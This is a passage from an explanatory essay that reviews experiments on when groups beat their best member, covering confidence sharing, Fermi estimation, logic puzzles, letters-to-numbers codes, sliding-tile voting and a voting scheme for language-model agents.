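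The objection does not make the 97 per cent figure wrong. A teacher who could hand in either the team's paper or the best student's would do well to choose the team's. But the figure gives little reason to expect that a team will solve a single hard problem that none of its members could solve alone. It is most relevant to formal problems that divide into parts.

The classroom teams also got a second attempt at the questions. Having some students retake the test alone would show how much this helped.

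### Pairs who share their confidence

Two people who disagree cannot settle a question by voting. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), the neuroscientist Bahador Bahrami and colleagues studied how such pairs decide in a simple visual task. Both people saw two brief displays of striped patches, one after the other, and each had to say which display contained the one patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. When they disagreed, they talked and chose together.

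A person's sensitivity is how small a difference in contrast they can reliably detect. Pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better member, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. They lost this advantage if they could not talk freely. Pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member, for instance when the researchers added visual noise to one person's display.

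Bahrami and colleagues explained both results with one model. Each person perceives the difference between the displays, *x*, blurred by random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. Each tells the other how confident they are, which the model represents as *x*/*σ*, with the sign showing which display they favour. The pair adds the two numbers and follows the sign of the sum. Sensitivity, *s*, is proportional to 1/*σ*. Adding the two reports adds the sensitivities, but it also increases the noise by a factor of √2, so the pair's sensitivity is:

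*s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2*

If both members have a sensitivity of 1, the pair reaches 1.41. If the weaker member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 times the stronger member's, or about 41 per cent of it, the pair does worse than the stronger member alone. The table sets the stronger member's sensitivity at 1. It compares confidence sharing with tossing a coin whenever the two disagree, and with the best possible way of combining what they saw, which gives a sensitivity of √(*s₁*² + *s₂*²).

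| Weaker member's sensitivity | Coin toss | Sharing confidence | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

If the stronger member of a pair would get a trial right 84 per cent of the time, the pair would get it right 92 per cent of the time if its members were equally matched, but only 80 per cent if the weaker member had a sensitivity of 0.2.

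The unequal pair loses because it treats equal confidence as equally good evidence. A poor observer sometimes feels sure because of a large random error, and the other person cannot tell this from confidence based on a clear view of the patch. To combine their evidence properly, the two would also have to weight each report by that person's sensitivity. In theory, even a very weak partner would then help slightly, as the last column shows.

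These pairs gained in the same way as the student teams. With only two possible answers, one member is always right when they disagree, and if both choose the wrong display they have nothing to discuss. The pair's answer on a single trial is therefore never better than both members' own answers. Over many trials, a pair outperforms its better member by picking the right answer in disagreements more often than that member does alone. On a hard puzzle with thousands of possible solutions, both members will often be wrong in different ways, and the model doesn't cover how they might then find a better solution.

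### Choosing the more confident answer without discussion

If pairs gain by comparing confidence, they may not need to talk. Asher Koriat tested this in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). Koriat took people who had answered alone and rated their confidence, paired them on paper, and used the more confident member's answer to each question. These nominal pairs outperformed their better member, as Bahrami's interacting pairs had.

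The method failed on questions that most people got wrong. On those questions, the more confident member was more likely to be mistaken, and the chosen answers were worse than those of the better individual. Koriat argues that confidence rises with how widely people share an answer rather than with whether it is true. People draw on much the same clues, and they feel sure when the clues that come to mind agree. For example, most of what a foreigner knows about Australia suggests that its capital is Sydney, so those who say Sydney may well feel surer than those who say Canberra.

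Relying on confidence and taking a majority vote therefore tend to fail on the same questions, those with an attractive wrong answer. A group working on a hard formal problem needs another way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as checking a proposed solution against the problem's rules.

Koriat's result shows that this kind of gain doesn't require discussion, but discussion may still add something. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* describes work by Allison Brennan and Jim Enns, who asked whether pairs gain from interacting or merely from having two independent chances. They concluded that interaction itself helped.

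### Members who learn from the discussion

Interaction can make group members individually more accurate, which a rule for combining finished answers cannot do. Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt called this group-to-individual transfer in *Why Groups Perform Better than Individuals at Quantitative Judgment Tasks* (2012). The usual explanation for good group estimates had been that groups give more weight to their better members. To separate the two explanations, Schultze and colleagues collected members' private estimates as well as the group's. They found that working in the group improved members' own estimates, and that this accounted for most of the group's advantage. They found little sign that groups weighted their members much better than a plain average would.

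Someone who has no idea how far apart two cities are may learn a useful reference distance from a colleague and apply it to the next pair of cities. In terms of Steiner's equation, the group has raised its own potential. The comparison with the best member then depends on when researchers measure that member. Suppose the best of three people is off by 30 per cent before the discussion and by 20 per cent after it. A group estimate that is off by 25 per cent is more accurate than this person's first estimate but less accurate than the second. Nominal groups help with this problem because their members cannot learn from one another.

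A much larger experiment also suggests that discussion improves estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, and then revised their individual answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups, or 20 people, gave a more accurate estimate than averaging the initial answers of the whole crowd.

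This compares one average with another, so it does not show that the groups beat their best members. Averaging thousands of answers does not remove errors that most people share. If nearly everyone underestimates a height, a bigger crowd only gives a more stable underestimate. Discussion can reduce a shared error if someone brings up a fact or a method that corrects it.

### Breaking an estimate into parts

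Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, Navajas and colleagues looked for the method that successful groups use. Their study in *Nature Communications* (2026), first released as *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, concerns what they call Collective Fermi Estimation. The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for estimating unfamiliar quantities by splitting them into more familiar ones. For example, a group can estimate the height of a tower by agreeing on how many storeys a building of that height would have and how tall one storey is.

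Splitting an estimate into parts helps if people know more about the parts than about the whole. Suppose that a direct guess of a building's height is typically wrong by a factor of three, while guesses of the number of storeys and the height of a storey are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, the product of the guesses will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. The errors sometimes cancel, and even when both are in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of only 2.25.

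The study included 900 people across three experiments. In the first, groups of four discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms without any advice on method. The researchers rated how far each group's conversation broke the questions into parts and how far it merely exchanged and combined first guesses. Groups that broke up the questions more were more accurate. According to ScienceAlert, participation in the successful groups was fairly even, so they did not owe their results to one dominant member. The first experiment could not rule out that abler groups may have been more inclined to choose the better method.

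The second experiment therefore assigned each group a method. Half of the groups watched a short video with instructions to share their initial estimates and combine them. The other half watched one with instructions to use the Fermi method, which means dividing the question, estimating the parts and calculating the answer. The Fermi groups did better by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Stafford in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Fermi group would beat a randomly chosen group from the other half about 57 per cent of the time.

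Stafford points out that 240 participants made only 30 groups in each half, too few for a well-powered study. If each group supplied a single score, a difference of 0.26 would be about as large as its standard error, so the finding depends on each group having answered several questions. However, the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and shared their data and code, and the first experiment's result was in the same direction.

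In the third experiment, everyone learned the Fermi method, but half worked alone and half in groups. Individuals improved with the method, but their averaged answers were still less accurate than the groups' estimates. Group members can correct how they divide the problem into parts as well as the numbers they use, which is not possible when finished answers are averaged. For example, one person may remember that a monument's steps are steeper than ordinary stairs, and another may notice that the group has counted a floor twice.

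This resembles the stage-by-stage pooling in Lorge and Solomon's model, except that the group has to invent the stages itself. It also meets Hill's second condition, since members combine their pieces in a single solution. But the third experiment compared groups with the average of individual answers, so the result shows an advantage over pooling, not over the best member. All the questions also had numerical answers, and an estimate can be useful when each part is only roughly right, whereas one wrong part can invalidate the whole solution to a logic puzzle.

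## Experiments on puzzles with one provable answer

When a logic puzzle has a single right answer, anyone can check a finished solution against the rules, so a group can recognise the right answer without voting or comparing confidence. Shaw used puzzles of this kind in a 1932 experiment, one of the earliest and most cited reports that groups outperform individuals.

### Shaw's river crossings

Shaw gave students three transport puzzles. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present. In the second, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two. All the missionaries can row but only one cannibal can, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The third is the Tower of Hanoi with three discs. The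 solver moves the stack from one place to another by way of a third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

Half of a social psychology class worked in five randomly formed same-sex groups of four, and 21 students worked alone. Everyone took the puzzles in the same order. The table gives the results Lorge and Solomon report and the success rate they calculated for groups under the truth-wins rule.

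| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Truth-wins prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Across the three puzzles, groups succeeded 53 per cent of the time and individuals 8 per cent. Shaw attributed the difference to group members catching one another's mistakes and rejecting bad suggestions. The errors on the husbands puzzle seem to fit this explanation, since 13 of the 21 individuals went wrong on the first move and none of the five groups did. But the other eight individuals got that move right alone. At that rate, a random group of four would have an 85 per cent chance of including such a person, and there would be a nearly 50 per cent chance that all five groups included one.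 The groups still had to pick out the right move, but they could have done so without correcting an error that every member shared.

Groups beat the truth-wins prediction by 14 points on the first puzzle and 7 on the third, but with only five groups, differences of that size could easily be chance. Nobody solved the missionaries puzzle alone, so the estimated individual rate is zero, though the true rate was presumably higher. If it was 10 per cent, 21 people would all fail about one time in nine, and three or more of five groups would contain a solver about one time in four. Both are unlikely to happen together, so something beyond pooled ability may have helped the groups on this puzzle.

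Lorge and Solomon suggest that groups may have learned more than individuals from one puzzle to the next. They also point out that two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none. Two groups therefore account for six of the eight successes, so a few able students could have produced much of the pattern.

Marquart's *Group Problem Solving* (1955) tested the point by experiment. Measured against nominal groups, the interacting groups lost most of their lead.

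The same correction can change the conclusion of a modern experiment. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, people answered 73.7 per cent of problems correctly in teams of three and 56.3 per cent alone. The paper warns that this difference is not evidence of group superiority and uses a truth-wins formula as its baseline. By that formula, three people working separately would include a solver 92 per cent of the time, so the teams scored 18 points below the baseline despite scoring 17 points above individuals. The formula overstates the deficit if nearly everyone fails the same problems, but the teams can hardly have beaten their best members by much, if at all.

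### When a proof persuades

Truth wins only if a lone solver can convince the others. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (1986):

1. The members agree on a system of concepts, such as the rules of arithmetic.
2. The problem contains enough information for a solution. A single equation with two unknowns does not.
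3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A student who guessed the right option on a multiple-choice test fails the fourth condition because they have no argument for it. Motivation can also fail outside the laboratory. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, quotes the business scholar Nate Meikle on people who want the right answer but also want to please their boss.

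Laughlin and Ellis found that groups working on mathematics problems largely met the truth-wins standard. Groups don't always meet it on logic problems, even though the answers can be proved. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Half worked alone and half in groups of three to five.

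On valid arguments, groups were right 81 per cent of the time and individuals 68 per cent. On invalid arguments, groups were right 70 per cent of the time and individuals 74 per cent. Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where they were right half the time, against 61 per cent for individuals. One such argument is that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is surely true, but it does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if every writer were a famous woman.

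Anyone who understands validity can prove this with that one counterexample. A student who takes "valid" to mean "reasonable" will not see why the counterexample matters, so the group lacks the shared concepts that the first condition requires. The size of the disadvantage is uncertain because the analysis counted 120 group members as separate results, though they formed at most 40 groups. This makes the differences look more reliable than they are.

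### The four-card problem

The best-known gains from discussion come from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

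Massolo and colleagues list success rates from three experiments, by Moshman and Geil (1998), Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and Mercier and colleagues (2016). The last two columns show how often at least one of four or six people working separately would solve the puzzle.

| Experiment | Alone | In groups | At least one of four | At least one of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 70% | 31% | 43% |
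| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | 31% | 43% |
| Mercier and colleagues | 20% | 63% | 59% | 74% |

The first two experiments suggest that groups found an answer none of their members would have found alone. The third is consistent with "truth wins" alone. One possible reason for the extra gain in the first two is that the problem has two parts. One member may see that the 7 matters and another that the 4 does not, so together they have the solution, as in Lorge and Solomon's model, in which members pool their solutions to each stage.

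Discussion appears to spread the answer by giving people reasons. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show one another their answers. Shared goals seem less important. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced the discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned to solve Wason's problem about as well. The researchers attribute this to the pooling of information and to the payoffs, from which bidders could see how they were doing.

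Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help much less on this problem than it does.

### Argument against confidence

A solver might persuade others by sounding sure, whatever the quality of the argument, and there is evidence for this even on mathematics problems. In an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), the more confident member was right in 24 pairs, and all 24 adopted that member's answer. The more confident member was wrong in 12 other pairs, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that confidence shaped what groups preferred whether or not the confident members were correct. A member who alone had the right answer but was unsure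 of it tended to keep quiet.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), suspected that guessing had made earlier results harder to interpret, because someone who picks the right answer without being sure of it may have no argument to offer. They therefore either counted an answer as correct only if it came with a sound justification, or used questions that people were unlikely to answer correctly by luck.

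The main puzzle concerns three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, since they don't know whether Linda is married.

In an online experiment, people answered this puzzle and then read one written argument against their answer, with no indication of how confident its author was. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of them could then justify the right one. None of the 19 who had answered correctly changed their minds. Those who had been most confident in the wrong answer were just as likely to switch as the rest. To check that the wording alone was not persuading people, Trouche and colleagues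 altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer held. Only one person in 26 then accepted it.

They next had students try the puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. The success rate rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis contained at least one solver, and all eleven ended with the right answer. In five of these, a single student won over peers who all agreed on a wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

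Three of the other eleven groups also found the solution, though none of their members had it at the start. But the groups, like the classroom teams, were making a second attempt, which weakens the evidence for a group advantage. Comparison with a nominal benchmark also shows little sign of a gain. If 22 per cent of people can solve a puzzle, 63 per cent of random groups of four will contain a solver, which matches the groups' success rate.

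A version with 151 French ten-year-olds used three arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer:

| Problem | Children right alone | Groups with a right member | Groups right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines making goods | 7% | 6 of 23 | 7 of 23 |
| Textbook problem | 13% | 9 of 23 | 14 of 23 |
| Stamp collector | 25% | 13 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

Groups fell short only on the easiest problem, which asks what a collector gains by repeatedly buying and selling the same stamp. Confident children with a wrong answer often persuaded their group. Johnson and Torcivia had found the same with pairs of adults in 1967. A child can solve the problem by adding and subtracting the payments in turn, but apparently finds it hard to show a confident friend why the intuitive answer is wrong. So a group's success may depend more on how easily a solver can refute the tempting error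 than on how many people can solve the problem alone.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when members share an incentive to be right but disagree about the answer. It should therefore help less when all members hold the same wrong belief.

### Finding the rule behind a row of cards

Psychologists use a task called collective induction to study how groups infer a rule from examples, as scientists often have to do. The experimenter chooses a rule for a row of playing cards, such as "two red cards, then a spade", and lays down one card that fits. The group then chooses a card to try next. If it fits, the experimenter puts it to the right of the last correct card, and if not, below it. The members propose hypotheses as the evidence builds up.

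Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately, and varied how much information they could obtain. The groups were as good as the second-best of the four individuals at proposing correct hypotheses, and as good as the best at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence already ruled out.

The difference arises because a single card can refute a rule, but no row of cards can prove one. A member who spots a conflicting card can show it to everyone. A member with the correct rule may still fail to convince the group, because other rules will always fit the same cards. For example, the sequence red, black, red fits both "alternate the colours" and "no two black cards in a row". Later experiments by Laughlin and others found that groups did about as well as their best member overall, but not better.

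### Letters-to-numbers problems

Letters-to-numbers problems combine a search for information with steps that anyone can prove, and they give the clearest strong group advantage in this literature. Laughlin, Bonner and Miner (2002), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*, introduced the task. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solvers must work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they:

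- propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters;
- propose the value of one letter, such as "A is 1", and learn whether it is true;
- may propose the whole code, in the version that Wiley and Jensen later used.

Suppose the secret code is A = 7, B = 2, C = 0, D = 4, E = 9, F = 6, G = 5, H = 1, I = 8 and J = 3. At the start, 3,628,800 codes are possible. A solver who asks for A + B receives the answer E. The solver can then infer that neither A nor B is 0 and that E is at least 3, but can't yet determine the value of any letter, and 161,280 codes remain possible.

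The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters and receives the answer DG learns that D is 4 and G is 5. This leaves 40,320 possible codes. The solver next asks for A + B + C + E and receives HI. These four letters stand for four of the eight remaining digits, and few sets of four have a total written with two of the other four digits, so only 528 codes remain.

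On the third trial, the solver asks for A + E + F and receives BB. Three different digits add up to at most 24, so BB is 11 or 22. Only 22 fits the earlier answers, so B is 2, H is 1 and I is 8. Four codes remain, and testing "A is 7" will cut them to two.

The table compares this with a solver who adds only two letters at a time, asking for A + B, F + J and B + H and getting the answers E, E and J.

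| Sums answered | Codes left with two-letter sums | Codes left with longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |
| One | 161,280 | 40,320 |
| Two | 13,440 | 528 |
| Three | 816 | 4 |

The third long sum was lucky, and a two-letter sum can be too. If the answer to A + B has two different new letters, the first must stand for 1, and only 21,600 codes remain. But averaged over all possible codes, a first sum of two letters leaves about 141,000 codes, three and a half times as many as the sum of all ten letters.

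Longer sums also require more reasoning. Logic determines the 528 codes, so a solver who misses half the implications will learn much less from the same answer.

### How large a group the task needs

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with groups of two to five. They tested 760 students, enough for 40 groups of each size and 200 people working alone, according to *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006). Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and proposed more complex equations. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals.

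Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The best-member benchmark rises with group size, so a group's lead over it should shrink beyond three members, although groups of five still beat it.

*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same pattern with 90 students, who worked as 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three. All worked on the same code and had at most ten trials, and a failure counted as eleven trials.

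| Solvers | Mean trials to solution |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 9.67 |
| Best of two individuals | 8.87 |
| Pairs | 8.87 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Groups of three | 6.7 |

Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between the groups of three and the best of three individuals, though there were only ten of each. Superior mathematical skill does not explain the difference, because 47 per cent of the people in groups solved a separate algebra problem, against 57 per cent of those who worked alone. The limit of ten trials probably hides some of the groups' advantage, because someone who would have needed fifteen trials counts as needing eleven.

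Wiley and Jensen also looked at groups in which exactly one member had solved the algebra problem. Groups of three seemed to benefit from this member, but pairs with one solver did no better than pairs with none. Perhaps a third person can break a deadlock or side with a skilled member whom the other member doubts. Four groups of three and nine pairs are too few to settle this.

### Why these groups beat their best member

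The results are compatible with three explanations: the members corrected one another's errors, found better strategies, or drew more conclusions from each answer.

Shaw attributed the groups' advantage to error correction, and Wiley and Jensen measured one form of it. Someone who has learned that A + B = F gains nothing by asking for F − B, but solvers often asked such questions. The 30 individuals asked 34 redundant questions, about 1.1 each, while the ten groups of three asked four, or 0.4 per group. Even if every redundant question wasted a whole trial, the difference would explain only 0.7 of the 3-trial gap between groups and individuals. Group members may also have caught other errors, such as false deductions, which this count leaves out.

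In Wiley and Jensen's experiment, the groups' equations revealed more than those of individuals. After a typical trial, the groups had enough information to identify 1.6 letters, against 1.2 for the best of three individuals. They apparently chose letters that connected well with earlier answers, as A + E + F does in the example. Their equations were hardly longer, averaging 2.4 letters against 2.1 for individuals, a difference that chance could explain. The 2006 groups did use more complex equations, which makes better strategies a plausible explanation for the groups' advantage.

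A later experiment tested the role of strategy directly by giving groups of three and individuals one of five instructions. Both did best when told to add all ten letters. Groups still generally needed fewer trials than the best of three individuals given the same instructions, which suggests that their advantage did not come only from being more likely to discover a good strategy.

The most plausible main source of the advantage is therefore the conclusions members draw from each answer, although none of these experiments measured their effect separately. One member notices that a sum of two digits cannot exceed 17, another that a certain letter cannot be 0, and a third combines the two. Each step is simple arithmetic, so the others can check it at once, and a valid deduction remains true whatever else the group finds. These are nearly the conditions under which Lorge and Solomon's stage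 model predicts a strong advantage. In collective induction, members cannot prove that their answer is correct, and the puzzle about Paul and Linda has too few steps to divide among them.

A good test would be to show individuals a list of valid deductions after each answer. If they caught up with the groups, that would confirm that missed deductions had held them back.

### Difficulty and time

The letters-to-numbers experiments all used ten letters, so they do not show whether the advantage would grow or shrink on a harder version of the problem. An experiment could vary the difficulty by coding six letters to six digits, or by letting the experimenter answer fewer questions, and compare groups with their best member in each version.

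In *Individual versus collaborative problem solving*, Sears and Reagin (2013) gave one demonstrable mathematics task to 110 American seventh-graders, 69 in ordinary classes and 41 in accelerated ones. Pairs did better than individuals in the ordinary classes, where the task was hard, and even exceeded the truth-wins benchmark. Individuals did significantly better than pairs in the accelerated classes, where the task was easy.

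A lack of room for improvement could explain why pairs did not gain on the easy task, but not why they did worse. Coordinating probably hurt their performance and brought little benefit. However, the two conditions used the same task with different pupils, and children in accelerated classes may also be more used to working alone or less willing to listen to a partner. The result also shows that a group does not always need three members to beat the truth-wins model.

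Fewer trials also do not necessarily mean less time. Wiley and Jensen's groups had to agree on an equation and then on a hypothesis in every trial, after each member had written down a hypothesis. They needed 6.7 trials, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. If their trials took more than 27 per cent longer than that individual's, the individual would have finished first. The groups would then also have used more person-time than three people who worked separately and stopped as soon as one of them found the code.

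## A sliding-tile experiment with groups that vote on each move

The letters-to-numbers experiments compared groups with their best member but kept the difficulty fixed. Steinbock and colleagues varied it in their 2002 study of the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game that 57 university students played both alone and in groups. Group members voted on every move instead of having to agree on a whole solution, and software combined their votes.

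### The puzzle and its difficulty

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. A player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap, one at a time, until the tiles match a given goal. Suppose the goal has the numbers in order with the gap at the bottom right, and the rows are now 1 2 3, 4 gap 6, and 7 5 8. Sliding the 5 up and then the 8 left solves the puzzle in two moves. Each of the other three possible first moves leaves the board three moves from the goal.

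Every move brings the board one step closer to the goal or one step further away, so a computer can label each move good or bad. A bad move adds two moves to the solution, because a good move has to make up for it. *Gender Differences in the Cost of Corrections in Group Work* (2021), a later experiment with the same kind of puzzle, scores players by their good moves minus their bad ones.

Steinbock and colleagues measured difficulty by the smallest number of moves to the goal. Easy puzzles needed 1 to 8 moves and hard ones 9 to 16. The hard puzzles were far from the hardest possible, since some boards need 31 moves and fewer than one in ten of the 181,440 solvable boards can be solved in 16 or fewer. But they are still hard enough for people. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006), students working alone on boards that needed 17 moves typically used several times that number.

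*Solving combinatorial problems* (2005) reports that people reliably solve sliding-tile puzzles by building a path systematically, without much search. Because most people eventually succeed, solution length distinguishes good players from poor ones better than success rate does.

### What the groups achieved

In the group games, members had 30 seconds to vote on each move, and the screen displayed the votes. Steinbock and colleagues had four hypotheses about the average player, the best player, the effect of difficulty and the time taken. The table gives the main results, and lower numbers are better throughout.

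| Measure | Groups | Solo players |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on hard puzzles, against the average player | 10.5 | 41.1 |
| Moves on easy puzzles, against the best player | 4.7 | 4 |
| Moves on hard puzzles, against the best player | 10.1 | 13.8 |
| Seconds on easy puzzles | 142 | 24 |
| Seconds on hard puzzles | 202 | 57 |

Groups had a weak advantage over the average player. They did significantly better on hard puzzles (t = 3.1, p < .05), but did not differ significantly on easy puzzles or on all puzzles together.

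Groups did slightly worse than their best member on easy puzzles and 3.7 moves better on hard ones, but neither difference was significant. The advantage on hard puzzles may be real, though the study did not establish it. The study is therefore not good evidence that groups beat their best member, or that they merely equal that member.

Groups took about six times as long as solo players on easy puzzles and about three and a half times as long on hard ones. The ratio fell because solo players needed more than twice as long for the hard puzzles, while the groups' time rose by only 42 per cent. The difference still grew, from 118 to 145 seconds. The gap was even larger in person-time, because each group had several people working at once.

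### How much weight the figures can bear

A few very bad games may account for much of the 41.1-move average. If nine players solve a puzzle in 15 moves and a tenth takes 276, their average is 41.1, although nearly all of them did well. A group would rarely produce such a game because it can easily outvote one lost player. This protection against very bad games is a real benefit, but a group could provide it without playing better than a typical member. Medians would help distinguish this protection from better typical play. Chambers analysed the logarithms of move counts, which also reduces the influence of extreme games.

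Steinbock and colleagues define quality as the number of moves above the shortest solution, but they label their tables as moves, so it is also unclear whether the figures are totals or extra moves. If 10.5 is a total, the groups played almost perfectly, and their hard puzzles must have come mostly from the easier end of the range. If the figures are extra moves, the best solo players made four unnecessary moves on boards that were never more than eight moves from the goal, which seems like a lot for them.

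The size of the groups' advantage depends on whether the figures are extra moves or totals. If they are extra moves and a typical hard puzzle needs, for example, 12 moves, full solutions averaged 22.5 moves for groups and 53.1 for individuals, a little over twice as many. If the figures are totals, individuals needed almost four times as many moves as groups. The groups' average on hard puzzles also differs slightly between the two comparisons, at 10.5 and 10.1, perhaps because these drew on different sets of games.

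Steinbock and colleagues do not report how many independent groups played. If they counted several games by one group as separate results in their t-test, the difference is less certain than it looks. The 57 students cannot have formed many groups, so a modest advantage over the best player would be hard to detect.

They also picked the best player in hindsight, so the groups were compared with a score that reflected luck as well as skill. Since the same students played alone and in groups, practice could have improved their results in whichever condition came second. This effect may be small, because when Chambers had students solve the same 17-move board six times, those who entered one move at a time showed no reliable improvement in the number of moves.

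In *Advances towards a General-Purpose Societal-Scale Human-Collective Problem-Solving Engine*, Rodriguez cites the 2002 study, which he co-wrote, for the claim that fluctuating participation can dramatically affect the quality of small groups' solutions. Comparing groups with individuals does not test this claim. But when a member misses a 30-second deadline, a smaller group makes the decision, so the number of votes on each move matters as well as the size of the group.

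### Why voting on each move can work

A majority vote on finished answers makes a group worse when most of its members are wrong. Voting on moves can avoid this problem, because a player who rarely finds a perfect solution may still choose most moves well.

Suppose that each player picks a good move 80 per cent of the time and that a puzzle needs 12 moves. One player then finds a shortest solution only 7 per cent of the time. If five players work separately, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one finds a shortest solution and about a 0.3 per cent chance that a majority do. If the five vote on each move and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks a good move 94 per cent of the time and gets all 12 right 49 per cent of the time. The group can therefore beat its best member without any discussion, much as in Lorge and Solomon's stage model.

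The same reasoning suggests why the advantage might appear only on hard puzzles. A player who chooses well with probability *q* on every move needs *d*/(2*q* − 1) moves on average to solve a puzzle that is *d* moves from the goal. Suppose *q* is 0.95 on easy boards four moves from the goal and 0.65 on hard boards twelve moves away. A solo player then needs 4.4 moves on the easy boards and 40 on the hard ones, while a group of five that votes on each move needs 4.0 and 23. Voting saves less than half a move on the easy boards and 17 moves on the hard ones.

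These chances are invented, and real players do not choose equally well on every board. Sometimes the right move pushes a correctly placed tile out of position. If most players avoid such moves, *q* falls below a half, and a group that votes is more likely to choose wrongly than a single player.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the same principle on a much longer problem. They had AI agents solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent was a separate call to a small language model, which received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and had to supply the next move. The system kept asking for answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability:

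*P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)*

An agent that errs once in a hundred moves would be expected to fail after about 100 moves on its own. By this formula, requiring the winning move to lead by three votes gives it a 34 per cent chance of completing the whole task without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives it a 99 per cent chance. Meyerson and colleagues chose a model that erred less often, and their system made every move correctly with a required lead of three.

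The method works only if the right move is the most likely vote and errors are largely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both. In the full task, however, errors clustered on certain moves. To reduce this, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

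The agents also shared a strategy, but people solving a sliding-tile puzzle may not. One member may be trying to finish the top row while another works on the left column. The best move depends only on the current board, so switching between plans doesn't necessarily matter if both members vote for good moves. But people who work out a sequence of moves step by step may not know how to continue when the group abandons it halfway.

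Some diversity can still help. According to *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams. Computer Science meets Psychology* (2016), a 2013 study had different Go-playing programs vote on each move and proved that, under certain conditions, such a team does better than a team of copies of the strongest program.

In 2025, more than 143,000 people played a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, choosing their moves by popular vote, and drew in 32 moves. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that on the fifth move 35 per cent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being chosen. Even a very large group can therefore be vulnerable to a tempting mistake. The result also reflects more than voting, because the players had five coaches and a forum with over 30,000 comments. No one knows how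 the strongest member of the crowd would have done alone.

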